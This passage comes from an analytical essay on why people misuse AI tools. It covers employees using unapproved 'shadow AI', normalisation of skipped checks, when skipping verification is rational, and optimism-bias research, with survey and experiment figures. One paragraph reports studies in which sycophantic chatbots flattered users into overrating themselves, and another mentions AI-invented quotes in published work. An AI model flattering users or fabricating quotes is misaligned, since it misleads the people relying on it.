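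Someone who has come across a source invented by an AI tool at least knows this can happen. She may still think it happens very rarely, which would be misunderstanding, or that she would spot it, which might be optimism bias. She may also check in ways she didn't think of when answering the question. *Verification Without Distrust* points out that chatbot users can regenerate an answer or ask the system to explain its reasoning. "Sometimes" could also describe a sensible student who checks the references in her essays but not the wording of her emails.

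The survey also suggests that some students knowingly accept the risk because earlier mistakes did them little harm. Of the students who answered about problems they had encountered, 55% said the result was a minor inconvenience or no real problem in the end, and 9% said it was serious. A student who once used a wrong date and lost nothing has learned that AI makes mistakes, but also that some do no harm.

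### Unapproved AI at work

Workplaces provide better evidence of knowing misuse because many have rules about AI, and researchers can ask employees whether they broke them. "Shadow AI" is the usual term for AI that people use at work without their employer's approval. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) recounts that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

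The largest study is by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a project of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including over 32,000 workers according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Employees who use AI reported how often they had done various things at work:

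| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes or more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines | 56% | 13% | 31% |
| Uploaded company information to a public AI tool | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| Used AI without knowing whether it was allowed | 44% | 18% | 38% |

In the study, 44% had broken a policy at some point, and 56% had used AI without knowing whether they were allowed to. Many people could have done both on different occasions. A large part of the misuse was therefore unknowing, even where it broke a rule.

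Among employees who reported a ban on generative AI, 67% had done things such as uploading company information, compared with 56% of those whose employer had a policy guiding its use and 33% of those with no policy. This is the clearest sign of knowing violation because the first group knew about the ban, although some may have uploaded the material before it took effect.

Gillespie and colleagues conclude that outright bans may be ineffective, but the figures don't establish this because they describe only employees who use AI. In a company with a ban, those who obey may not use AI at all, which leaves the rule-breakers to answer the question. Companies may also write policies because their staff are already uploading things. A survey of more than 6,000 students at UK universities suggests that bans restrain many people. *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (Times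 Higher Education, 2026) reports that 67% of those who use AI in their studies say they would not use it for an assessment if told not to, though students have an obvious reason to say so.

*Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) reports a newer survey that asked directly about knowledge of the rule. Wakefield Research questioned 1,250 office workers at large companies in Australia, Japan, the UK and the US in April 2026 for the software company PagerDuty. Janke reports that 66% had used AI at work while believing that company policy did not permit it, and that 34% had entered customer data into public tools. The base for the 66% is unclear because Janke gives it once as a share of all the office workers and once as a share of those who had used AI. PagerDuty also sells products to companies worried about unapproved AI use.

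Some of these employees may have committed what Reason calls misventions, knowing the rule but not the risk. The security company BlackFog came closer to asking about the risk itself when it surveyed 2,000 employees in the UK and US (IT Brief New Zealand, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*, 2026). According to TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026), 60% were willing to accept security risks by using unapproved tools if this helped them work faster or meet deadlines. This is good evidence that many employees would accept some risk, but it doesn't show that they had a realistic idea of its size. BlackFog, too, has a commercial interest in the problem.

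Managers often give a more innocent explanation. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 32 senior staff at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organisations, all but one of which had noticed unapproved AI use. The interviewees mostly blamed data leaks on a lack of awareness, saying that staff didn't realise the material was sensitive or didn't know which tools were approved. But they were describing other people's motives, and an employee who gets caught has good reason to claim ignorance. The interviewees also said that people turned to public tools because the approved ones were slow to arrive or couldn't do the job, and that administrators with special access rights installed tools without asking. One interviewee admitted to using unapproved AI for a technical report. Ignorance and impatience both seem common, but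 the interviews can't show how common each is.

### What makes a shortcut attractive

Nearly every account of why people knowingly take the risk mentions deadlines and workload. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees under more strain at work also used AI more complacently (a correlation of .31), although complacent use could itself cause mistakes and strain. Butler (2026) writes in *Shadow AI in government* that most employees who use unapproved tools are trying to keep up with their work rather than get round a policy. She reports that 34% of professionals use such tools, as do 27% of government professionals, for whom approval of new software is often slow.

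The approved way of working can also be too slow, or there may not be one. One infrastructure manager told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that an organisation working in five-year planning cycles can't take advantage of a new technology. Another said people looked for their own solution when the approved tools couldn't handle the data they had. *Lurking in the shadows*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports a survey of employed Americans in which 52% said their employer provided approved AI tools but only 33% said the tools fully met their needs. BlackFog found that 63% of respondents thought it acceptable to use AI without the IT department's oversight if there was no approved option. These cases are close to what Reason calls necessary violations, where people have to break a rule to get the job done, except that the work is usually possible without AI and would just take longer.

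People are also more likely to break a rule if they don't expect anyone to enforce it. *Shadow AI Threats Grow* reports that 21% of respondents in BlackFog's survey thought their employer would "turn a blind eye" as long as the work was on time. In the American survey, which covered 1,003 people in August 2025 according to MarketingProfs, 57% of those who used unapproved tools said that their direct manager knew and approved. An employee in that position may reasonably doubt that she is breaking a rule. Habitual violators are sometimes right when they tell themselves "It's what they [the company] really want," one of the justifications that Reason lists.

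Low odds of punishment don't fully explain why users knowingly take the risk, however. In Janke's survey, 48% of the employees who had used AI outside company policy had faced formal consequences such as a warning, though some of them may have stopped afterward. The survey also found that 81% believed their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders, which would make the rules easier to dismiss.

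Seeing colleagues misuse AI may make users more willing to do the same. Gillespie and colleagues found that 63% of employees had seen or heard of others using AI inappropriately. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* simulates this peer effect, using a measure of overreliance that weights unchecked use by how wrong the answer was. Average overreliance settled at about 0.30 when simulated users could share their experience of the AI but were not influenced by seeing others skip checks. It rose to about 0.51 when other people's unchecked use made skipping checks more appealing. The model assumes the peer effect exists, so it shows how much harm the effect could do but not how strong it is in a real office.

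Finally, the person who saves the time often doesn't bear the loss. An employee may put customers' records into a chatbot, for example, and Butler notes that in government the records may be those of citizens or the police. In BlackFog's survey, 69% of presidents and top executives put speed above privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff. Senior people may gain more from speed and suffer less from a leak. They may also feel entitled to accept a risk on the company's behalf, since that is more their job than an assistant's.

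### How shortcuts become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the gradual acceptance of such shortcuts "the normalization of deviance". She introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On previous flights, hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets, but the shuttles returned safely, and engineers came to treat some damage as acceptable. You On AI's *Diane Vaughan* summarises her argument that the organisation redefined acceptable risk through a series of decisions that were each reasonable at the time. Vaughan argued that the disaster did not result from managers' wrongdoing.

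Skipping checks when using AI can gradually become normal. An employee skips one check because of a deadline, and nothing goes wrong. Next time she needs less of an excuse. After some months she no longer thinks of it as skipping, and a new colleague who watches her work learns that this is how the team does it. Any further shortcut then lowers a standard that has already slipped.

Each step seems safe because an unchecked error often goes unnoticed. Suppose a tool gets one draft in five wrong and somebody complains about one wrong draft in ten, so that one draft in 50 draws a complaint. An employee who sends out 20 unchecked drafts has about a 67% chance of hearing no complaints, although on average four of the drafts are wrong. In the overreliance model, users similarly learn whether an answer is right only when they verify it, and otherwise get a noisy and overly favourable impression.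 Normalisation can therefore turn an informed risk-taker into someone who misunderstands the tool, because she may gradually lose sight of the failure rate she knew when she took her first shortcut.

Managers can go through the same process. One infrastructure organisation that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied had had some privacy breaches, but its interviewee said they had not seen enough risk to justify drastic enforcement. At another, staff were already using ChatGPT before there was a policy, and "the inertia of that has continued". The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to the makers of AI too. According to the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Rehberger argues that companies are coming to treat language models' output as reliable and safe even though the models do not consistently follow instructions.

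The comparison with Challenger is imperfect because the engineers knew the seals were damaged. In an office, a long run without trouble may mean that people are ignoring warnings, but it may also mean that the old rule was too strict. A team that stops checking a tool's spelling corrections, for example, has probably learned that those checks were unnecessary. To find out which explanation is right, someone has to check a sample of the unchecked work.

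### When skipping a check is reasonable

Breaking a rule is sometimes the right choice. Reason's main example of a "correct violation" comes from the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. The emergency procedure was for the crew to gather in the accommodation area, and most of those who did so died. Some divers ignored it, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and survived. A less dramatic example is an office worker who asks a public chatbot to shorten a published press release. If the company bans public chatbots to protect its secrets, the worker breaks the ban without exposing any.

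Even a good user of an AI tool will sometimes accept its errors. In one case in the overreliance model, the AI's answer is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% of the time and wrong 10% of the time. If accepting answers unchecked is still the best choice, a user who knows these figures exactly will accept a partly or wholly wrong answer one time in five. Each decision was right given what she could know, but an investigator who saw only the bad results might conclude that she had been careless.

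Professional guidance accepts that the amount of checking should depend on the circumstances. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), the American Bar Association's Opinion 512 tells lawyers that the right amount of verification depends on the tool and the task, and that earlier testing can justify less of it. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) tells students to verify every reference that a general chatbot generates, but only a 25% sample of what a tool extracts directly from research papers. It argues that checking everything equally wastes time and teaches poor judgement. On average, a 25% sample will catch only a quarter of the errors, although finding one is a good reason to check the rest.

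The argument for skipping checks gets stronger as tools improve, as the earlier example of the informed user shows. A check costs her $400, and an error costs her $1,500 and other people $3,000. Skipping the check is best for her if the error rate is below about 27% ($400 ÷ $1,500), but best for everyone together only if it is below about 9% ($400 ÷ $4,500). The original rate of 20% was between those two thresholds, where she gains by skipping the check at other people's expense. If a better model lowers the rate to 5%, an unchecked draft costs everyone together $225 on average, so requiring a $400 check wastes $175. A rule requiring the check, which was right for the old model, is then wrong for the new one, and a user who ignores it is making the better choice for everyone.

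This argument depends on counting harm to others and losses too rare for the user to have seen. Suppose that at the 5% error rate, one error in 500 costs somebody $5 million, perhaps because it exposes a client's secrets or goes into a safety calculation. Only one draft in 10,000 ends this way, but this adds $500 to the average cost of an unchecked draft. The total rises from $225 to about $725, so the $400 check is again worth doing. Someone who writes 200 unchecked drafts a year would work for 50 years, on average, before causing such a loss. She will almost certainly conclude from her own experience that skipping the check is safe. She also couldn't pay $5 million, so most of the loss would fall on other people even if a court held her responsible for all of it.

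Confidential data may be the most practical example. Someone who pastes a client's file into an unapproved tool can't undo it by checking later, and usually sees no consequences. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 IBM study which found that one in five organisations had suffered a breach due to shadow AI, and that breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of it. Shadow AI may not account for the whole difference, because organisations that control their staff's AI use badly may control other things badly too. Even so, the amount is far more than most employees would have in mind when they save an hour on a report.

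Reason thought that people discount such losses because they are rare. He gave the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized. Only two officers were available to supervise three operations in different parts of the ship, and the master had no direct way of knowing whether the doors were shut. The crew had probably broken the same kind of rule before without harm. Management had also refused to pay for warning lights on the bridge, which the company's other ferries later received for a few hundred pounds each.

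## Optimism bias: knowing the risk but not applying it to oneself

People can also discount a risk by deciding that it mainly affects others. The optimist in the earlier example knows that his tool gets one draft in five wrong, but he puts his own rate at one in 50. He doesn't misunderstand the tool's general error rate, but he hasn't knowingly accepted a 20% risk either, because he thinks his own risk is 2%.

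A user who thinks he is less likely than others to be caught out by AI errors might be right, since some users write better prompts or notice more errors. To find out whether he is biased, somebody would have to count the errors in his own drafts, and psychologists have rarely had that kind of information about the people they study. Most have instead asked people to compare their own chances with other people's.

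### Comparing oneself with the average person

The American psychologist Neil Weinstein published the best-known study of this kind in 1980. He asked 258 students to compare their chances of experiencing various events with the average student's. Kruger and Burrus report in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* that the students on average thought they were more likely than others to experience good events, such as owning a home or living past 80, and less likely to experience bad ones, such as getting lung cancer or having a heart attack before 40.

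*Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual test for optimism bias. People rate their own chance of experiencing an event on a scale from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). Someone who circles −2 for heart disease may be right, for example because she exercises and has healthy parents. But a whole group can't be below its own average, so if the mean answer for a bad event is below zero, researchers conclude that the group is too optimistic.

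Weinstein's students were more optimistic about events they thought they could control. Klein and Helweg-Larsen (2002), in *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, combined 27 samples and found the same relationship, although its strength varied with nationality and student status, among other factors. In a COVID-19 study of more than 8,600 people, *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, participants were much more optimistic about avoiding the virus than about how ill it would make them. They also thought they had much more control over whether they caught it, which accounted for part of the difference.

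Chatbot users probably feel a good deal of control, because they choose the tool, write the prompt and read the answer before using it. Some of the optimism that comes with control is reasonable. Harris and colleagues point out that the average risk of lung cancer covers both smokers and non-smokers, so a non-smoker is generally right to think his own risk is below average. Likewise, a user who looks up every reference is right to think he is less likely than average to pass on a fake one. Users are wrong to lower their estimate of their own risk because of a precaution that they rarely take or that doesn't work.

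### Why people might think they are safer than others

The simplest explanation is that people believe what they want to believe, perhaps because it makes them less anxious. The evidence on mood fits this only partly. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, in *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?*, reanalysed two experiments that put students in a happy, sad or neutral mood. Sad students rated their own risks higher than neutral students did, clearly in one experiment and less clearly in the other. Happy students rated their own risks no lower than neutral students did, but they rated the average student's risks higher.

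Kruger and Burrus suggest instead that people asked to compare themselves with others mostly think about themselves. For example, a student asked whether she is more likely than average to own a home thinks that she probably will and answers "more likely", forgetting that most other people will too. This would make people too optimistic about common good events and rare bad ones, but too pessimistic about rare good events, such as owning an island, and common bad ones, such as catching the flu.

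Kruger and Burrus tested this on 50 students with 28 events, and the answers went in the predicted direction for 27. On a seven-point scale, students put themselves 0.45 points above the midpoint for common events and 1.06 points below it for rare ones. Whether the event was good or bad mattered much less. However, when students rated their own chances and the average person's separately, which forced them to think about both, the usual optimism appeared for both good and bad events. They concluded that self-focus and wishful thinking may both contribute.

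If the self-focus explanation is right, AI users will seem more or less optimistic depending on which outcome a researcher asks about. Most users would probably say they are less likely than average to lose a job over an AI error, because that is rare. They might not say the same about receiving a wrong answer, which happens to nearly everyone.

Weinstein suggested that people also compare themselves with a stereotype. Someone who doesn't resemble his picture of a typical heart attack victim may decide that he is safe, even if the differences have nothing to do with heart attacks. Similarly, an experienced analyst might picture the typical victim of a hallucination as a lazy student who pastes in whatever the chatbot writes. Being unlike that student won't help her if the chatbot invents a plausible report in her own field.

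The size of this effect matters because a user's decision to skip a check depends on his own risk, not other people's. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd report that in studies with data on actual risks, the bias seems to come more from overestimating other people's risk than from underestimating one's own. A user who overestimates other people's risk but judges his own correctly will still check as often as he should.

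### How correct answers can look optimistic

Harris and Hahn (2011) raised a more serious objection in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*. They showed that the usual test can indicate optimism in a group even when nobody in it has made a mistake.

Suppose that a disease will strike 10 people out of 100, and that all 100 somehow know their own fate. The 90 who will escape it know that their risk is zero, which is a little below the average of 10%, so they circle −1. The ten who will get it circle +3, the highest number available. The mean answer is

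**(90 × −1 + 10 × 3) ÷ 100 = −0.6**

By the usual test, this group is too optimistic, even though every answer is correct. The ten unlucky people would each have to answer +9 to bring the mean up to zero, but the scale stops at +3.

Real people don't know whether they will get the disease, but many know something relevant, such as a family history of it. If they use that information properly, the mean still comes out below zero, though by less. Small samples add to the problem, because a random group of 20 people should contain two who will get the disease but is more likely to contain fewer than two (39%) than more than two (32%).

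Another distortion arises because people tend to overestimate rare risks, since there is more room for error above a low number than below it. Suppose 10% of people will get a disease, but everyone believes the figure is 20%. A warning sign appears in 80% of those who will get the disease and in 20% of the others. Starting from the 20% figure, people with the sign should put their own risk at 50%, and people without it at about 6%. Only 26 people in 100 have the sign, so the personal estimates average about 17%. This looks optimistic next to the 20% they consider average, but it is too pessimistic, since the true figure is 10%. People who made the same mistake about the risk of relying on a chatbot would check its work more than they needed to.

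Some evidence suggests that the response scale affects how much optimism a study finds. Harris and colleagues cite a study that found more optimism on a scale from −4 to +4 than on one from −100 to +100. The wider scale leaves more room for the unlucky minority to report their higher risk.

Shepperd, Klein and colleagues, including Weinstein, argued the other side in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013). They divided unrealistic optimism into four types, by whether researchers compare people's estimates with other people's chances or with the facts, and whether they judge individuals or groups. They argued that the criticisms mainly apply to the type in which groups compare themselves with others. Harris and colleagues accept that the statistical objection directly challenges only this type, but add that most of the research is about it.

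Kruger and Burrus had already avoided part of the problem in a second study. They asked about half of 101 students to compare themselves with the median student, defined as someone more likely to experience the event than about half of the university's students and less likely than the other half. More than half of a group can be below its average, but not below its median. In 35 of 36 cases, these students still rated themselves less likely than the median student to experience rare events and more likely to experience common ones. So they were making a real mistake, but it led to pessimism about rare good events as well as optimism about rare bad ones.

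Research on AI tools could avoid the problem by comparing people's estimates of a tool's errors with the actual number, which researchers can count. If 100 colleagues each say that 2% of their drafts contain errors, and a check of all the drafts finds errors in 20%, the group is too optimistic regardless of the scale used.

### A search for wishful thinking

If people are truly optimistic, they should expect more than their share of rare good things, whereas the statistical objection predicts that they will expect less. Harris and colleagues tested this by asking 102 female students at Cardiff University to rate their chances of 40 events compared with average, on a scale from −5 to +5. Like Weinstein's students, they rated themselves below average for bad events (a mean of −0.32). But they also rated themselves below average for good events (−0.46), many of which the researchers had chosen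 to be rare, such as marrying a millionaire or starting on a salary above £40,000. The perceived frequency of the events accounted for 58% of the variation in ratings between them, and how much the students wanted them to happen explained none of the rest.

The next four studies gave everyone the same information about a risk but varied whom it threatened. In one, 95 students looked at a grid of hospital beds in which black squares marked beds contaminated by an often fatal virus. They estimated the chance that they, or a student called Sarah, would get a contaminated bed. Their estimates were slightly higher for themselves than for Sarah, but the difference was not statistically reliable. In another, 389 Americans imagined rolling dice for money or a container of poison landing near a city's water supply. They judged an outcome more likely when it was bad than when it was neutral, which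 is the reverse of optimism, and again it made no reliable difference whether the outcome would affect them.

The last two studies used real money. People on a London campus estimated the chance of drawing a red counter at least once in four draws from a bag of six counters, one of them red, putting the counter back after each draw. The true chance is 52%. Some participants would lose £5 of their own if red came up, while others estimated the chance that another player would lose £5. Those who could lose their own money did not give lower estimates in either study, and they gave higher ones in the second.

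These experiments are good evidence that people don't simply lower their estimate of a risk because it threatens them. They are weaker evidence about someone like the optimist, who relies on his own skill. Skill can't affect whether someone gets a clean hospital bed or which counter they draw from a bag, so the experiments removed the sense of control that usually accompanies optimism. Harris and colleagues also note that in real life people have to look for information about a risk, and may be biased in how they look. A user who remembers the errors he caught but never looks for the ones he missed could reason well from what he knows and still be too optimistic.

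### Learning from good and bad news

Some psychologists think that optimism persists because people learn more from good news than from bad. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, describe the standard experiment. For each of 80 bad events, participants estimate their own chance of experiencing it, see how common it really is, and then estimate again. If the true rate is 30%, someone who said 40% might come down to 32%, while someone who said 20% might go up only to 23%. Many studies have found that people move further towards the true figure when it is good news.

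Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that the pattern is a statistical artefact. One problem is that experimenters can misclassify good news as bad. Suppose a man thinks he has a 10% chance of being robbed, perhaps because he rarely goes out, and that people like him generally have a 40% chance. He then learns that the general figure is 30%. This is good news, because the general risk is lower than he thought, and he could sensibly lower his own estimate. But the experimenters compare 30% with his 10%, classify it as bad news, and count his failure to raise his estimate as optimism. Shah and colleagues found no evidence of optimistic updating in their five experiments. They added that nobody, including them, yet had a robust test for it.

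Garrett and Sharot replied that the uneven learning remained in two earlier studies that had asked participants for both estimates and sorted the news correctly. They also reanalysed data from 32 people and found that the participants departed further from the ideal way of revising beliefs after bad news than after good.

The two sides also disagreed about good events. Shah and colleagues had found that people seemed pessimistic when they learned how common these were, but Garrett and Sharot attributed this to the choice of events. Most people already expect to attend a friend's birthday party at some point in their lives, so they can hardly raise their estimate. Most of the events on the list were also uncommon, which left more room for people to lower their estimates than to raise them. When Garrett and Sharot simulated participants who guessed at random, lists like this produced a false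 bias in all 1,000 simulated experiments. They then made a new list of everyday events with rates centred on 50%, and reported that people learned more from good news about both good and bad events.

This reply answers several criticisms but doesn't settle the dispute. Both sides have shown that the experiment can produce a bias when there is none, and each has mostly found fault with the other's version. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* points instead to a widespread "conservatism", in which people revise their beliefs too little. If people learn more from good news, an AI user will quickly accept that a new model makes fewer mistakes but be slow to accept that it makes many in his own field. If people are merely conservative, he will be slow to accept either.

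### Attempts to reduce the bias

In 1983, Weinstein had participants list the things that affected their chances of experiencing an event, then showed some of them other people's lists. According to *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias*, those who saw the lists became less optimistic, which led him to think that self-focus was an important cause of their optimism. They had perhaps given themselves credit for their precautions without realising that other people took precautions too.

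Later attempts were less successful. In *Resistance of Personal Risk Perceptions to Debiasing Interventions* (first published in 1995), Weinstein and Klein presented information about risk factors in several ways, but people's optimism largely persisted. They also describe mixed results from earlier health research. A few studies had persuaded people to take more precautions by telling them about their own susceptibility, but others had not changed how people saw their risk, or had changed it too little to affect their behavior.

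Kulesza, Doliński and colleagues (2023), in *3–6-9 “Threatened-Me” Rule*, got a much stronger result by having people imagine scenarios themselves. In two online experiments, 1,330 participants came up with either optimistic or pessimistic scenarios about COVID-19 infection. The pessimistic scenarios eliminated the bias, while the optimistic ones made no difference. An AI user could do something similar by describing how a false figure might get from a chatbot into his own report without his noticing. But the experiments measured the bias by comparing people's estimates for themselves and others, so its disappearance doesn't show that the estimates became accurate or that anyone became more careful.

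### Less bias without more caution

Several studies link optimism to carelessness. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd mention research in which people who thought their risk was below their peers' were less likely to use contraception or get a flu vaccine. Those findings are correlations, but Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd also mention experiments on driving. When researchers led participants to believe they had an above-average risk of causing an accident, the participants were more likely to say they would wear a seat belt and drive more slowly.

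Izydorczak, Dolinski and colleagues (2023), in *Do unbiased people act more rationally?*, found something less expected. They combined six studies of 2,409 people in Germany, Italy, Poland and the United States, all from the summer of 2020, before there was a COVID-19 vaccine. About 52% of participants were optimists, who thought they were less likely than others to catch the virus, and 15% were pessimists. The remaining 33% gave themselves and others the same risk, and the researchers called them realists. When asked on an 11-point scale whether they would take a vaccine, the realists were the least willing:

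| | Share of participants | Average willingness (1 to 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 52% | 6.98 |
| Realists | 33% | 6.36 |
| Pessimists | 15% | 7.38 |

The realists didn't rate the overall risk lower than the other groups. They also didn't seem to have rushed through the questions, since those whose times were available took about as long as everyone else. Two further studies found the same difference in willingness. The first found no sign that a feeling of control explained it. In the second, the realists were closer to the middle on whether the vaccine or the illness was the greater threat.

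The differences are small, and the question was hypothetical. Izydorczak and colleagues also couldn't tell whose estimates were accurate, so some "realists" may have misjudged their risk. A nurse on a COVID-19 ward who rated her risk as average would have counted as a realist, even though her risk was probably above average. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people become more careful once they stop thinking of themselves as exceptions. An AI user who learns that he is no better than his colleagues at spotting errors may start checking more, or he may conclude that he doesn't need to check because his colleagues seem to manage without it. If an error would do him little harm, he may also become an informed risk-taker who estimates the risk accurately and still doesn't check his drafts.

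### Surveys about AI

In a representative survey of Poles, respondents thought AI posed more risk to others than to themselves. Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me* reports that the perceived risk rose with social distance, from "you and your close ones" to someone in the same city, a Polish citizen, and finally "a person in the world". Women saw more risk than men, but the pattern was the same for both. Paweł Muniak, a psychologist at SWPS University, attributes it to unrealistic optimism. But the article gives no figures or sample size, and some respondents may have had good reasons for their answers. A retired farmer, for example, has less reason than most people to worry about losing work to AI.

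In *Substance or Spectacle?*, Ford (2026) analysed answers from about 5,100 employed Americans to a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey. About 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years, but only 40% expected a major impact on themselves. Ford says this gap can't count as evidence of bias, because nobody yet knows how much AI will affect each worker. Instead, he asked whether the gap was smaller among people who used AI a lot. Of those who expected a major impact on workers generally, about 59% of heavy users also expected one on themselves, compared with 49% of light users.

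Ford thinks using AI makes its effects on one's own job easier to imagine. He acknowledges that heavy users may also have jobs that are more exposed to AI. The survey took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so few of the heavy users can have used chatbots heavily for long. It also asked about a "major impact", which could be positive.

Both surveys measure how people expect or fear AI will affect society, not misuse of AI tools. People can worry a great deal about losing their jobs to AI and still think they would notice if a chatbot gave them a false figure.

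Research on misinformation comes closer, because researchers ask people about their own chance of being misled. *Cognitive load, emotional asymmetry and the third-person effect* (2026) describes the "third-person effect", people's tendency to think that the media influence others more than themselves. It suggests that with AI-generated misinformation, knowing about AI may matter more than knowing about the subject. For *We Are Equally Vulnerable?* (2026), Fu and Li collected 726 questionnaires about such misinformation and found that people recognised it could easily influence them too. This counts against a strong optimism bias, at least for false content that other people spread. The finding may not apply when a user asks his own chatbot a question and expects an honest answer.

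Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* (2025) reports that people who used AI overestimated how well they had done. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that they left all the thinking to the AI and so had few clues to how well they were doing. Normally the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most, but according to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, this difference disappeared when people used AI. Participants who understood AI better were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately.

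This is the best sign so far that general knowledge about AI doesn't stop people from overestimating themselves. But users could overestimate their scores because they think the AI is better than it is, which is misunderstanding, or because they think they are better than other users at working with it, which is closer to optimism bias.

Chatbots may encourage the second belief. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* reports experiments in which people talked to chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. The agreeable ones made people more certain of their views and more inclined to think themselves better than average. The last experiment had 1,183 participants. If this carries over to everyday work, a user whose chatbot often praises his questions may come to trust his own judgement of its answers too much.

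None of these studies asked users to estimate how often a tool's errors get into their own work and into other people's, and then compared the estimates with a count of the errors. A company could do this fairly cheaply by asking its staff for both estimates, checking a sample of each person's drafts for errors, and seeing whether those who underestimated their own rate also checked their work less.

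For now, the clearest examples are anecdotes about people who knew the general risk. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotes in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. A publication also fired a reporter who covered AI after his story about a rogue AI agent included quotes that an AI had made up. Both writers may have thought they would notice a fake quote, but they may also have been short of time or used the wrong notes by mistake. Axios mentions a March 2026 paper on service workers which found that the main reason they didn't check AI content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. Even someone who didn't overestimate their own ability could skip the check for that reason.

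## How to tell which kind of misuse it is

An unchecked document looks the same whether its author misunderstood the tool or knowingly took a risk. One way to tell, based on the decision rule, is to change either what the author knows about the tool's error rate or how much they would lose from an error, and then see whether they start checking.

### Changing information and stakes

For each of the three users in the earlier example, a check costs $400 and the tool gets one draft in five wrong. The table shows how much each user expects to lose by skipping the check, and whether that loss is enough to make them start checking.

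| | At first | Told the true error rate | Own loss doubled | Own loss ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken user | $50 | $1,000 (checks) | $100 | $500 (checks) |
| Optimist | $100 | $100 | $200 | $1,000 (checks) |
| Informed user | $300 | $300 | $600 (checks) | $3,000 (checks) |

If users are told the true error rate, only the mistaken user changes his behaviour, while only the informed user responds to a doubling of the loss. The optimist responds to neither, because he needs evidence about himself. If a colleague checked 20 of his old drafts and found errors in four, he might accept that his own rate is 20% too, and his expected loss would rise to $1,000.

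A tenfold increase in the loss makes all three users check, so it doesn't show which kind of user someone is. A researcher should therefore start with a small increase, though even that can mislead. A mistaken user with $30,000 at stake expects to lose $300 at first, and doubling the loss makes both her and the informed user check.

Some people start checking a tool's work only if they both learn its true error rate and face a larger loss from errors. Suppose a user thinks the tool gets one draft in ten wrong and would lose $1,500 from an error, so she expects to lose $150 by skipping the check. Correcting her belief raises her expected loss to $300, as does doubling the loss from an error, but neither change alone is enough to make her check. Both together raise it to $600, and she starts checking. To detect such people, an experiment needs four groups: one that gets only the information,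 one that faces only the larger loss, one that gets both and one that gets neither.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes three similar influences on whether people rely on AI: how accurate they think it is, how accurate they think they are themselves, and what they stand to gain or lose. These don't match the three users exactly. People who are confident in their own answers often rely on AI less, whereas the optimist relies on it more because he trusts himself to notice its errors. The paper also describes overreliance as typically unintentional, which hardly fits the informed user, who knowingly accepts the risk.

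### Experiments that change one thing at a time

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied only the information participants received. They showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants could then pay to use the tool themselves and would win $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. Each participant named the most they would pay, and the computer drew a random price. If the price was no higher than the bid, the participant paid it and used the tool. This procedure gives people a reason to bid what they think the chance is worth.

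The average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants who expected the tool to fail as often as before, and who cared only about their average winnings, would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids therefore fell as failures rose, but by 6 cents instead of 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may have made even those who saw one failure doubt that they would succeed. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with the information half of the test. A user who carries on after hearing the true error rate may have known it all along, but she may also have doubted the figure or thought it didn't apply to her task.

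On the stakes side, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show mathematically that people can overrely on AI even with perfect information. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or works out her own. She accepts the AI's answer if

**chance the AI is right ≥ chance she is right − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)**

For example, suppose a right answer earns her $10, a wrong one costs her $10, and working it out takes effort she values at $2. The last term is then 0.10. If she would be right 85% of the time and the AI 80%, she accepts the AI's answer, because 0.80 is more than 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75. If the reward and penalty are $100 each, the last term shrinks to 0.01 and she does the work herself, because 0.84 is more than 0.80.

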